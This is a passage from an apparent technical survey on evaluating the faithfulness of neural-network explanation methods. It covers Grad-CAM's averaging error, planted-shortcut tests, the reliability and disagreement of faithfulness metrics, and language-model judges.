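When $r$ is above 0.5, the birds become informative again, and the altered region's correct share of the attribution is no longer 100%. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to find the lowest acceptable share for a perfectly accurate network. Adding the region to an empty input raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, and adding it to the rest of the photograph raises accuracy from at most $r$ to 1. The average of these gains is at least $(1.5-r)/2$, out of a total gain of 0.5, so the region's share should be at least $1.5-r$. The share SHAP gave the region fell as $r$ rose for watermarks, as expected,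 but not for the other alterations. Zhou and colleagues find this troubling because SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values. However, the two shares need not match, because SHAP divides up the score for one photograph, while the bound is based on dividing up accuracy over the whole dataset.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test of attention weights on beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The network became more than 97% accurate, so it was clearly using these words. In its first training run, the words received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as importance values, though not against reading them as a description of the mechanism. The network combined information from neighbouring words before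 it computed the attention, so a high weight on "beer" could partly reflect the "the" in front of it.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before relying on it. A developer would plant a signal like the one they are worried about, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the method finds it. This can show that a method is unsuitable for the task, but a method that finds a planted watermark may still miss a different flaw in the real network.

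Artificial scenes are another way to control what a network can learn. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) pairs computer-generated pictures with 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones, and marks the pixels relevant to each question. It tests ten explanation methods on a network that answers the questions. One of its two scores is the share of importance that falls inside the marked pixels, and the other uses the pixels' ranking by importance. Some of its conclusions contradict those of earlier comparisons.

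Because the questions vary, a network can't do well just by recognizing the picture, so accuracy is more informative than it is for ordinary photographs. But the network may also need pixels outside those marked as relevant to the question. To find the colour of the only small sphere, for instance, it may have to rule out the other objects. A faithful map could then give those objects some importance and score lower as a result.

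### Shortcuts that nobody is looking for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured whether a network relies on a planted signal. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were photographs of dogs, X-rays of knees, and X-rays of hands, which the network sorted by bone age. After training, they took images that had no signal and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the proportion that switched to the class with the planted signal, which they call the spurious score. They treated a network as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

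They then compared each explanation with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two for images that contain the tag. In the "ignores" columns, a lower score is better.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
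| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. For dogs, the plain gradient's maps were closer to the tag-only map for the normal network than for the network that relied on the tag. A bright tag in one of these maps is therefore weak evidence that the network was using it. The methods also struggled to detect reliance on the blurred background.

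Some of these false alarms may reflect small but real effects. The spurious score counts only changes in the predicted class, but a tag can shift the class scores without changing which class ranks first. Comparing the class scores with and without the tag would show these shifts. Zhou and colleagues' test has the same gap between decisions and scores.

Adebayo and colleagues mainly asked whether explanations help when the developer doesn't know which shortcut to look for and has only images without it. On such images, they compared the maps of a network that relied on the tag with those of a normal network. For images of hands, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They concluded that none of the methods could reliably reveal the unknown tag.

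That is an important practical limit, but not necessarily a failure of faithfulness. If an image has no tag, a faithful attribution can't highlight one. At most it could mark the empty corner where the tag would have been, and a developer would struggle to understand why. The lower similarities are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and proposes a score that works across different types of explanation. It reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. The only attribution methods Adebayo and colleagues tested were gradient methods, so their results don't directly apply to LIME, SHAP or Grad-CAM.

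### Networks built by hand

An evaluator who sets the weights by hand doesn't have to infer what the network learned. The three-feature model, for example, can be written as a small network:

$$f(A,B,C,D)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-A-B)+0.4\,C+0\cdot D.$$

The new input D has a weight of zero, so any importance an explanation gives it is an error. But even complete knowledge of a network doesn't determine how to divide credit between features that can replace each other, such as A and B. Occlusion gives each of them 0 and the Shapley value gives each 0.5, and both results follow correctly from the same formula.

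Hand-built networks are best for testing claims that should hold under every definition of importance, such as that an unused feature should get no credit. Zhou and colleagues make this point about LIME and SHAP, which define importance differently but would both be clearly wrong if they highlighted features the model ignores. The conditional version of SHAP is an exception to this rule, since it gives credit to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one. Its defenders could reply that it measures something different, but it would mislead a developer looking for the inputs a network uses.

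*AttributionLab* (2023) makes the whole setting synthetic so that the evaluation is valid by design. It acknowledges that such settings may look primitive next to networks trained on real data, and presents them as a laboratory check for explanation methods before deployment. This seems sensible, because a failure on a network of a few neurons reveals a definite fault that someone can trace, although a pass doesn't show that the method works on larger networks.

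### Grad-CAM's averaging error

A very small network, worked through by hand, shows an error in Grad-CAM. Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has one feature map with two positions, whose values are 1 and 2. The network multiplies the first value by 3 and the second by −1, then adds the results to get a score of 1. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients, (3 − 1)/2 = 1, and multiplies the whole map by that average. The resulting heatmap has values 1 and 2, so it marks the second position as more important to the score, although that position lowered it.

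| Position | Value in the map | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Gradient times value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

Grad-CAM marks the second position most strongly, although that position lowers the score. The last column gives each position's true contribution, and these contributions add up to the score of 1.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose using that last column. HiResCAM multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

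$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}=\sum_k\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. If the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer, the logit is a weighted sum of the values in the feature maps plus a constant, and each gradient is the corresponding weight. HiResCAM's values are then exactly the terms of that sum, grouped by position. With more than one fully connected layer, neither method has this guarantee.

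Grad-CAM is already exact for networks that average each feature map before a single linear layer, and on these networks the two methods give identical maps apart from a constant factor. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among them. Zhou and colleagues used a ResNet-34, so their experiments could not have detected the averaging error.

To measure the error, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that they ended in one fully connected layer without averaging. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 classes of object. HiResCAM's distance from them was necessarily zero, because the researchers computed the true contributions with the same formula as HiResCAM. The Grad-CAM result shows that gradients in trained networks vary enough across positions for averaging them to matter.

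### Highlighting what the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested CAM-based methods on a network whose output cannot depend on part of the image. They took a version of VGG16 whose last feature maps measure 14 by 14, and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. The remaining rows still depend on some pixels lower in the image, because each convolution combines neighbouring positions. Tracing these connections back to the input showed that the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the image, could not influence the output.

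They then trained the network on ImageNet. Its top choice was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block, so it was still a reasonable classifier. To give the explanation methods something to highlight, the researchers made two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the usable part and another of the same species in the unusable strip. For one set they joined the upper part of one real photograph to a strip from the bottom of another, and for the other set they used an image generator. The score is the size of the map inside the strip relative to the whole map:

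$$\mu=\frac{\lVert\Lambda_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert\Lambda\rVert_2}.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the heatmap at full image size, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct value is zero. The table gives $100\mu$ for several methods that, like Grad-CAM, add up weighted feature maps.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
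| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

An even map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM put less weight on the strip than on the rest of the picture. Because the score uses squared values, 22.7 means the strip held about 5% of the map's squared intensity. But the network could not have used any of the strip, and a reader would see a second animal highlighted as if it had contributed to the prediction. Grad-CAM maps generally change when an evaluator randomizes the network's weights, so a method can pass that test and still highlight pixels that have no effect on the prediction.

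This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. In the two-position example, suppose that the network ignores the second value instead of subtracting it. The gradients are then 3 and 0, which average 1.5, so Grad-CAM gives (1.5, 3), assigning the ignored position twice as much importance as the one the network uses.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that this happens in a simple network with random weights, one convolutional layer and one linear layer that ignores the lower half of the map. If the layer has $V$ filters and $V$ is above 20, Grad-CAM's average value at any position is at least

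$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2.$$

Here $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the feature map, $h'$ and $w'$ are its height and width after pooling, $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights, and $m$ is the patch of the image at that position. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't black, whether or not the network uses that position. With random weights, though, the average has to be above zero, because the sum of the maps is as likely to be negative as positive and the ReLU discards the negative cases. The experiment on the trained network is more worrying, because training could have removed the problem but didn't.

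HiResCAM got the best possible score, zero, but it made the opposite error by leaving out pixels that can affect the output. Its map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% had no influence. The convolutions carry information from the pixels in between up into rows that the network uses. HiResCAM assigns their contribution to those higher rows, so its guarantee applies to positions in the last feature map, not to pixels. A test that only penalizes highlighting in the unusable strip can't detect this error and would also pass an entirely blank map.

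### Overlap with an object

Many studies use a known answer that is much easier to obtain, an outline of the object or tumour drawn by a person, and check how much of the heatmap falls inside it. But the outline shows what the network should use, which may differ from what it does use. Draelos and Carin argue that researchers should not judge an explanation's correctness this way, because an accurate heatmap for a network that recognizes trains by their tracks will overlap poorly with the train.

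They measured intersection over union, the area shared by the map and the object divided by the total area the two cover. On the modified ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1%, and on the modified DenseNet they scored 29.4% and 28.9%. Grad-CAM overlapped the object more on both networks despite its averaging error, probably because averaging spreads the map over more of the object.

Overlap is especially misleading when developers train a network to produce better-looking maps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a ResNet-50 to identify three types of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices. They trained it once normally and once with an extra objective, which rewarded Grad-CAM maps that moved along with the image when the software flipped or cropped it. These are the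 averages over five splits of the patients:

| Measure | Normal training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest point lies in the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of importance in the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

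Overlap with the tumour clearly improved, while the removal tests gave one better result, one worse and one tie. Akter and colleagues conclude that the maps became better located but not generally more faithful. The insertion and deletion areas both rose by 0.05, which could also happen if the second network kept a higher probability on incomplete scans. These scores compare two networks as well as two sets of maps, so either could account for the differences.

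Earlier research found that the tumour type in this dataset can also be predicted from other parts of the scan, partly because of how the slices were selected. For pituitary tumours, both networks were more than 94% accurate, but the brightest point of the map lay inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. The maps may be poor explanations, or they may accurately show that the networks use the surrounding anatomy.

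Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, avoided this ambiguity by planting the shortcuts themselves. They placed small pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and arranged the images so that a coloured patch, the type of background or an overall colour tint predicted the label. Then they compared ways of training a network to use the clothing. Some methods penalized the network when its heatmaps highlighted areas outside the clothing. Another added training images that showed only the clothing.

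Penalizing the heatmaps raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on images of the clothing alone improved the heatmaps less but raised accuracy on complete images by up to 4.8 points. It also made the networks better at classifying the clothing by itself, though this is weaker evidence because they had been trained on such images. The method that most improved the heatmaps was therefore not the most effective at changing what the networks used.

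When the background was a strong shortcut, training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the removal score fell for all six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP. The score can fall even as the network improves, because a map of the original network can be very faithful if it correctly highlights the shortcut, and a better network may be harder to explain.

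A study of lung scans shows the problem with relying on overlap alone. In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) trained five networks on 1,190 CT slices and defined three scores for Grad-CAM: overlap with the tumour, the drop in confidence after removing the highlighted region, and agreement between training runs. The paper reports no values for these scores and bases its conclusions on the heatmaps of ten scans. Its abstract says that Grad-CAM is much less faithful for the vision transformer, but its analysis calls the transformer's maps the most precise. The overlap score would not have resolved this contradiction, because it divides the overlap by the area of the tumour alone, so a map that highlights the entire scan would get a perfect score.

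When a heatmap missed the tumour, Panboonyuen suspected a shortcut in DenseNet-161 and unfaithful localization in ResNet-101. The heatmaps alone can't support either diagnosis. Both networks average their last feature maps before a single linear layer, so Grad-CAM has no averaging error there, and the bright edges in DenseNet-161's heatmaps may well be real evidence of a shortcut. Covering the edges of the scans and rerunning the network would test this directly.

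## Whether the metrics agree and can be trusted

For most networks nobody knows the right explanation, so researchers have to rely on metrics such as deletion areas, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Like any measuring instrument, these metrics should be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give consistent results, and valid, meaning that they measure what their users think they measure. The number of bright pixels in a heatmap is reliable, since everyone who counts them gets the same number, but it isn't a valid measure of faithfulness because counting them doesn't test the heatmap against the model.

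### Consistency from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and explained its predictions for all 10,000 test images. They used the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the score back through the layers as LRP does. For comparison, they added the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

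They scored every map with AOPC, the average drop in the model's score as pixels are replaced. One version replaced the most important pixels first, and the other started with the least important, so that a good map should make the score fall slowly. A third metric was the correlation between each pixel's importance value and the drop in score from replacing that pixel alone. They ran each metric with two kinds of replacement pixels, the dataset's average colour and random colours.

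To measure consistency, they treated each image as an examiner who ranks the explanation methods, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

$D_o$ is how much the rankings differ between images, and $D_e$ is how much they would differ by chance. A value of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for AOPC with the most important pixels first and the average colour as fill. Without the edge detector, which this metric fairly consistently ranked low, the value fell to 0.37. The lowest value for the single-pixel correlation was 0.04.

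An accurate metric can have a low alpha. If SHAP describes this network better on ships and the plain gradient describes it better on frogs, an accurate metric will rank them differently on different images. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores depended on the class of the image. But when alpha is low, a method's average score is a poor guide to any single heatmap, even though the averages here were very precise because they covered 10,000 images.

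Different metrics also agreed poorly about the same method's maps. The correlation between the single-pixel metric and AOPC with the most important pixels removed first ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. That could be because the two metrics measure different things. This explanation is less plausible for AOPC with the two fills, where the results correlated at only 0.57 to 0.77, because both fills were supposed to represent a missing pixel.

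The two versions of AOPC correlated at 0.77 for SHAP, which probably means they disagreed. A good map should have a high AOPC when the important pixels are removed first and a low one when the unimportant pixels are. Unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed one of the scales, which they don't mention, the images where SHAP did well on one test were mostly those where it did badly on the other. This may be because the network's score for some images falls quickly whichever pixels are removed.

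### Telling real explanations from random ones

Testing validity requires pairs of explanations where one is known to be more faithful. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful explanation:

$$D(F)=P\big(u\succ_F v\;\big|\;u\succ v\big).$$

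Here $u\succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ scores it as more faithful. For $v$ they used random importance values, and for $u$ they used explanations from LIME, occlusion, plain gradients or integrated gradients. They tested six metrics on two text classifiers, BERT and a convolutional network, with 8,000 pairs for each classifier and dataset. These are the averages over three datasets:

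| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation of values with the score as words are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of values with the score as words are deleted | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of top words to delete before the prediction changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
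| Whether deleting the top word changes the prediction | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric looks far worse than guessing, but deleting one word rarely changes a prediction, so most pairs are tied, and ties count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest averages and needed few runs of the model.

Their method assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. They prove that if this is wrong for a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. But nobody knows how large $\varepsilon$ is. When Hooker and colleagues tested plain and integrated gradients with retraining, neither did better than a random order.

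In the three-feature model, a metric's diagnosticity depends on which explanation the tester assumes to be faithful. Suppose comprehensiveness is calculated for the top feature only. The Shapley values put A first (breaking the tie alphabetically), which scores 0. A random order scores 0.4 if it puts C first, which happens a third of the time, and 0 otherwise. If the Shapley values are assumed to be faithful, they never score higher than a random order, so the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness is zero. If occlusion's values are assumed to be faithful, C comes first and scores higher than a random order two thirds of the time, so the diagnosticity is two thirds.

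Diagnosticity also varies between studies. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticity of only 0.394 for normalized comprehensiveness and 0.349 for normalized sufficiency. Ties may be part of the reason, but the figures also varied more between tasks than between explanation methods, so a metric validated on film reviews may not be valid for news articles. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations written in words, and edits the models so that one explanation is faithful and another is not.

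Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested metrics by making explanations worse by a known amount. They fitted a logistic regression to artificial data and took each feature's value times its coefficient as the correct explanation. Then they shuffled a growing share of the explanations between rows, so that more predictions were paired with another case's explanation. A valid metric's score should get steadily worse as that share grows. They compared the area under an ablation curve, which is similar to a deletion score, with the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which adds noise to the $k$ highest-ranked features and measures how far the prediction moves in either direction. The area under the ablation curve got steadily worse, but PGI did not.

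PGI probably failed because it measures sensitivity to small changes, whereas the "correct" explanation in this test describes what happens when a feature is set to zero. In a logistic regression, noise of a fixed size shifts the logit by an amount that depends on the coefficients of the disturbed features, not on their values in that row. Shuffling the explanations only assigns the same sets of features to different rows, so the average shift in the logit stays the same. The shuffling can therefore change PGI only through the conversion of logits to probabilities.

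Researchers can also check a metric without knowing the correct explanation. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework that tests whether a metric's scores stay nearly the same under slight noise and change clearly under heavy disruption. A metric could pass both tests and still measure the wrong thing.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025) tested fidelity metrics on decision trees, whose rules can be inspected. Shanklin and colleagues quote the study's conclusion that some metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". How much this undermines the metrics depends on what counts as the correct explanation of a tree. If the correct explanation is the list of features the tree checked, a removal test can rightly give it a low score, because a tree that checks feature A before feature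 B can use B instead when A is missing.

### When explanations disagree and metrics disagree

Two explanation methods disagree when they give different accounts of the same prediction, as occlusion and the Shapley value do for the three-feature model. Two metrics disagree when they rank the same explanations differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) compared six explanation methods across four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also asked data scientists how they resolve such conflicts, and concluded that the field needs principled metrics for comparing explanations.

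Metrics can settle which explanation method is most faithful only if they agree with each other or there is a reason to prefer one of them. On four public tabular datasets, Barr and colleagues found little consensus between PGI, the ablation curve and a third metric, the bottleneck distance. The bottleneck distance compares the overall shape of each method's explanations with the shape of every other method's, and gives the best score to the method most like the rest. Barr and colleagues point out that if most of the methods are poor, the one with the best score will probably be poor too. The metric also can't rank two methods on their own, because they always tie.

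Agreement between metrics can also be misleading. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics with similar mechanisms tend to rank methods similarly. For example, pixel flipping, insertion and deletion all alter an image step by step. If an evaluator uses only these three and they produce the same ranking, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they may share the same faults.

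### Better scores without better explanations

In Tomsett and colleagues' study, the edge detector was among the best methods, ahead of SHAP, when the least important pixels were removed first. The edge detector gives low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas with the average colour removes little that the network needs. SHAP was also at a disadvantage because its lowest values are negative, so this test removed the evidence against the predicted class first. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and removing that evidence could hardly raise its confidence on them. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, the two methods that produce negative values did better than random.

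Poppi and colleagues showed in 2021 that a deliberately useless heatmap can score almost perfectly on a common metric for Grad-CAM and its relatives. The metric multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the class probability drops. Their heatmap, "Fake-CAM", is 1 at every pixel except one corner pixel, where it is 0, so the image and the class probability barely change. Sufficiency has the same weakness if there is no limit on how many features an explanation can include. Comparing explanations of equal size removes this problem.

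A developer can also improve the scores by changing the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia et al., 2023) showed that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can improve greatly while a text classifier's predictions and explanations on ordinary texts stay the same. This is possible because the scores depend on texts with words removed, which are out-of-distribution, so the classifier can treat them differently.

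Suppose that an explanation of the three-feature model's full input selects A, and that real inputs never consist of A alone or of B and C without A. A developer changes the model's score for A alone from 1 to 1.4, and its score for B and C from 1.4 to 0. Comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 1.4, and sufficiency improves from 0.4 to 0, the best possible result, even though the explanation and all the scores on real inputs stay the same. The metrics are still correct about the altered model, which does depend on A for the two inputs whose scores changed, but the change doesn't help a user who only has real inputs.

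An explanation method's score sometimes improves for a reason other than the one its developers give. Several recent versions of integrated gradients replace the black reference image and the straight path with a path produced by a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested the starting image and the shape of the path separately, on three datasets and two kinds of network. Straightening the path while keeping its ends fixed left the results as good or better. A straight path from random noise, with no generative model, matched or beat, on deletion and insertion, both generative versions they tested. Averaging over several noise images did best of 15 methods on seven of nine measures.

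Kavak and Wachinger also criticize DiffIG, a method that trains part of its system to improve the same insertion and deletion score that its developers use to evaluate it. In the developers' own experiments, DiffIG kept 96% to 99% of its best score with that part switched off, so most of the gain came from elsewhere. Kavak and Wachinger's experiments are good evidence that high scores don't require the generative model, but weaker evidence that the maps made from noise are more faithful, because that conclusion also relies partly on deletion and insertion.

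### What a leaderboard adds up

Toolkits such as Quantus, a library of metrics, and OpenXAI, a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, make evaluations easier to repeat because everyone can run the same code with the same settings. But repeatable results don't show that a metric measures faithfulness, and which method ranks first can depend on a default setting.

The ranking of explanations under PGI, a metric included in OpenXAI, can change with the number of features disturbed, $k$. Barr and colleagues used PGI on a dataset of spam emails to compare integrated gradients calculated from different reference inputs. References from the opposite class scored best when PGI disturbed up to 11 features, a sample of the training data scored best from 12 to 41, and the median of each feature scored best above that. With one kind of noise, random explanations scored better than those calculated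 from the median. OpenXAI reports the area under the curve over different values of $k$, which avoids picking one value but still requires deciding how much each value should count.

Averaging over several metrics hides differences between methods. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, ranked 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images and averaged the ranks over six metrics. On a vision transformer, Grad-CAM tied with a smoothed version of integrated gradients at an average rank of 3.33. But Grad-CAM's maps were much less stable under small changes to the image, with a sensitivity of 0.40 compared with 0.15. The average rank doesn't help someone who needs only faithfulness or someone who needs only stability, and the two would choose different methods.

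Half of the average score rewards much the same property, because three of the six metrics restore the top-ranked parts of an image and track the network's confidence or accuracy. But Kowsar and colleagues class only one of the three as a measure of faithfulness, and the other two as measures of localization. They also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This doesn't affect insertion or deletion, but it changes what infidelity measures, because infidelity depends on the size of the map's values.

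Even an ideal average wouldn't produce one ranking for every use. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 for ImageNet but 7.78 for CT scans. SmoothGrad was the best method for eye scans on the same type of network and the worst overall on the vision transformer. A leaderboard is more useful as a list of methods to test on one's own model than as a reason to adopt the top-ranked one. It should report each metric separately and include random explanations and an edge detector as baselines.

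### Asking a language model

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) tried a way to evaluate explanations that needs far fewer resources. They asked a language model, GPT-5.4, to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, actionability and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 received a description of the task and the data, the type of model, the name of the explanation method and the explanation itself. For explanations of single predictions, it also received the prediction and some of the input's values. It had to rate faithfulness, defined as how closely the explanation reflected the model's real reasoning, without being able to run the model being explained.

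For SHAP and LIME explanations, the faithfulness ratings had a correlation of −0.127 with a removal test, so explanations that did better on the test got, if anything, slightly lower ratings. The ratings had a correlation of 0.749 with the stability of the feature ranking. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP was generally more stable than LIME and also got higher ratings.

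Removal tests have enough problems of their own that the low correlation doesn't settle the matter. The information GPT-5.4 received is a better reason for doubt. The three-feature model has the same Shapley values as a model that adds up its features. If both were the same type of model, GPT-5.4 would receive identical prompts for them, even though the values correctly predict the effect of every removal only for the additive model. If a software error swapped the values of two equally believable features, GPT-5.4 couldn't detect it from the prompt.

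GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings seem to depend heavily on the explanation method's reputation. The prompt named the method, and the choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the ratings. GPT-5.4 also rated explanations of logistic regression higher than those of more complex models. That is reasonable as a general expectation, since simple methods describe simple models better, but it doesn't measure whether a particular explanation is faithful. The ratings also changed somewhat when the prompt told GPT-5.4 to answer as a manager or an end user, although faithfulness doesn't depend on who reads the explanation.

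Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues also compared the language model's ratings with those of 48 people and found a correlation of 0.693 over 32 combinations of explanation and quality. This supports using a language model to predict which explanations people will find clear or simple. Agreement with people doesn't show that it can judge faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people can't see whether an explanation matches the model either. The correlation for faithfulness alone was 0.8, but it came from only four explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present their system as a complement to human studies and technical metrics, not a replacement, but for faithfulness even that claim seems too strong. A language model that could alter inputs and run the model being explained could carry out the removal tests itself.

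Automated judges can also be unreliable. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automatic classifiers labelled a language model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful in 10,276 cases. One labelled about 83% faithful and the other about 70%. They agreed on 73% of the cases, but much of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass-or-fail metrics for written explanations. They gave opposite verdicts on 48% of the cases in one dataset, about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

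### Different questions or measurement error

If the metrics for attributions are all imperfect measurements of one thing, researchers should look for the most accurate one. Shanklin and colleagues think this is mostly the wrong way to see it, because the metrics often ask different questions. They write each metric in the form

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big],$$

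where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model score. The first part, $\nu$, is the set of comparisons, meaning the altered inputs that the metric compares with the original and how often it uses each. The assessment rule $\ell$ determines what counts as a good result for one comparison. The aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results into one number. Six of the eight metrics they analyse look like this:

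| Metric | Comparisons | Good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the selected features | Score falls | Average |
| AOPC | Input after each step of removal | Score falls | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the selected features | Score stays high | Average |
| PGI | Input with noise in the top features | Score moves either way | Average |
| Infidelity | Input after random changes | Drop equals the sum of the values | Average |
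| Faithfulness correlation | Input without random sets of one size | Drops follow the sums of the values | Correlation |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make. PGI and AOPC also differ in how they assess changes in the model's score, which matters when a feature counts against the predicted class. Perturbing that feature may raise the class's score, which improves PGI but worsens AOPC.

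To show that such differences can reverse rankings, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on/off features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions, calculating infidelity for single removals and the other two metrics for the top two features:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
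|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one metric, and any two metrics rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features alone yield only 1 of the 20 points. There is no sampling noise here and no doubt about how to remove a feature, so measuring more carefully wouldn't make the metrics agree.

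Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement. People may define faithfulness differently, for example as concerning a model's behaviour or its internal computation. They may agree on the definition but apply it to different claims. Or they may test the same claim with instruments that make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think their eight metrics differ mainly because they test different claims. One reason they give is that the common form reproduces each metric exactly, so the metrics differ in the quantity they define, not in how well they compute it.

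Two metrics with different formulas can still be rough measures of the same underlying faithfulness, just as mercury and electrical thermometers respond to different physical quantities but both measure temperature. The difference in formulas is therefore not enough by itself to show that the metrics measure different things. The better argument is about what an explanation claims. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) could be a prediction about removing single features or a way of picking two features that are enough on their own. Until someone decides which, there is no single fact for the metrics to measure well or badly.

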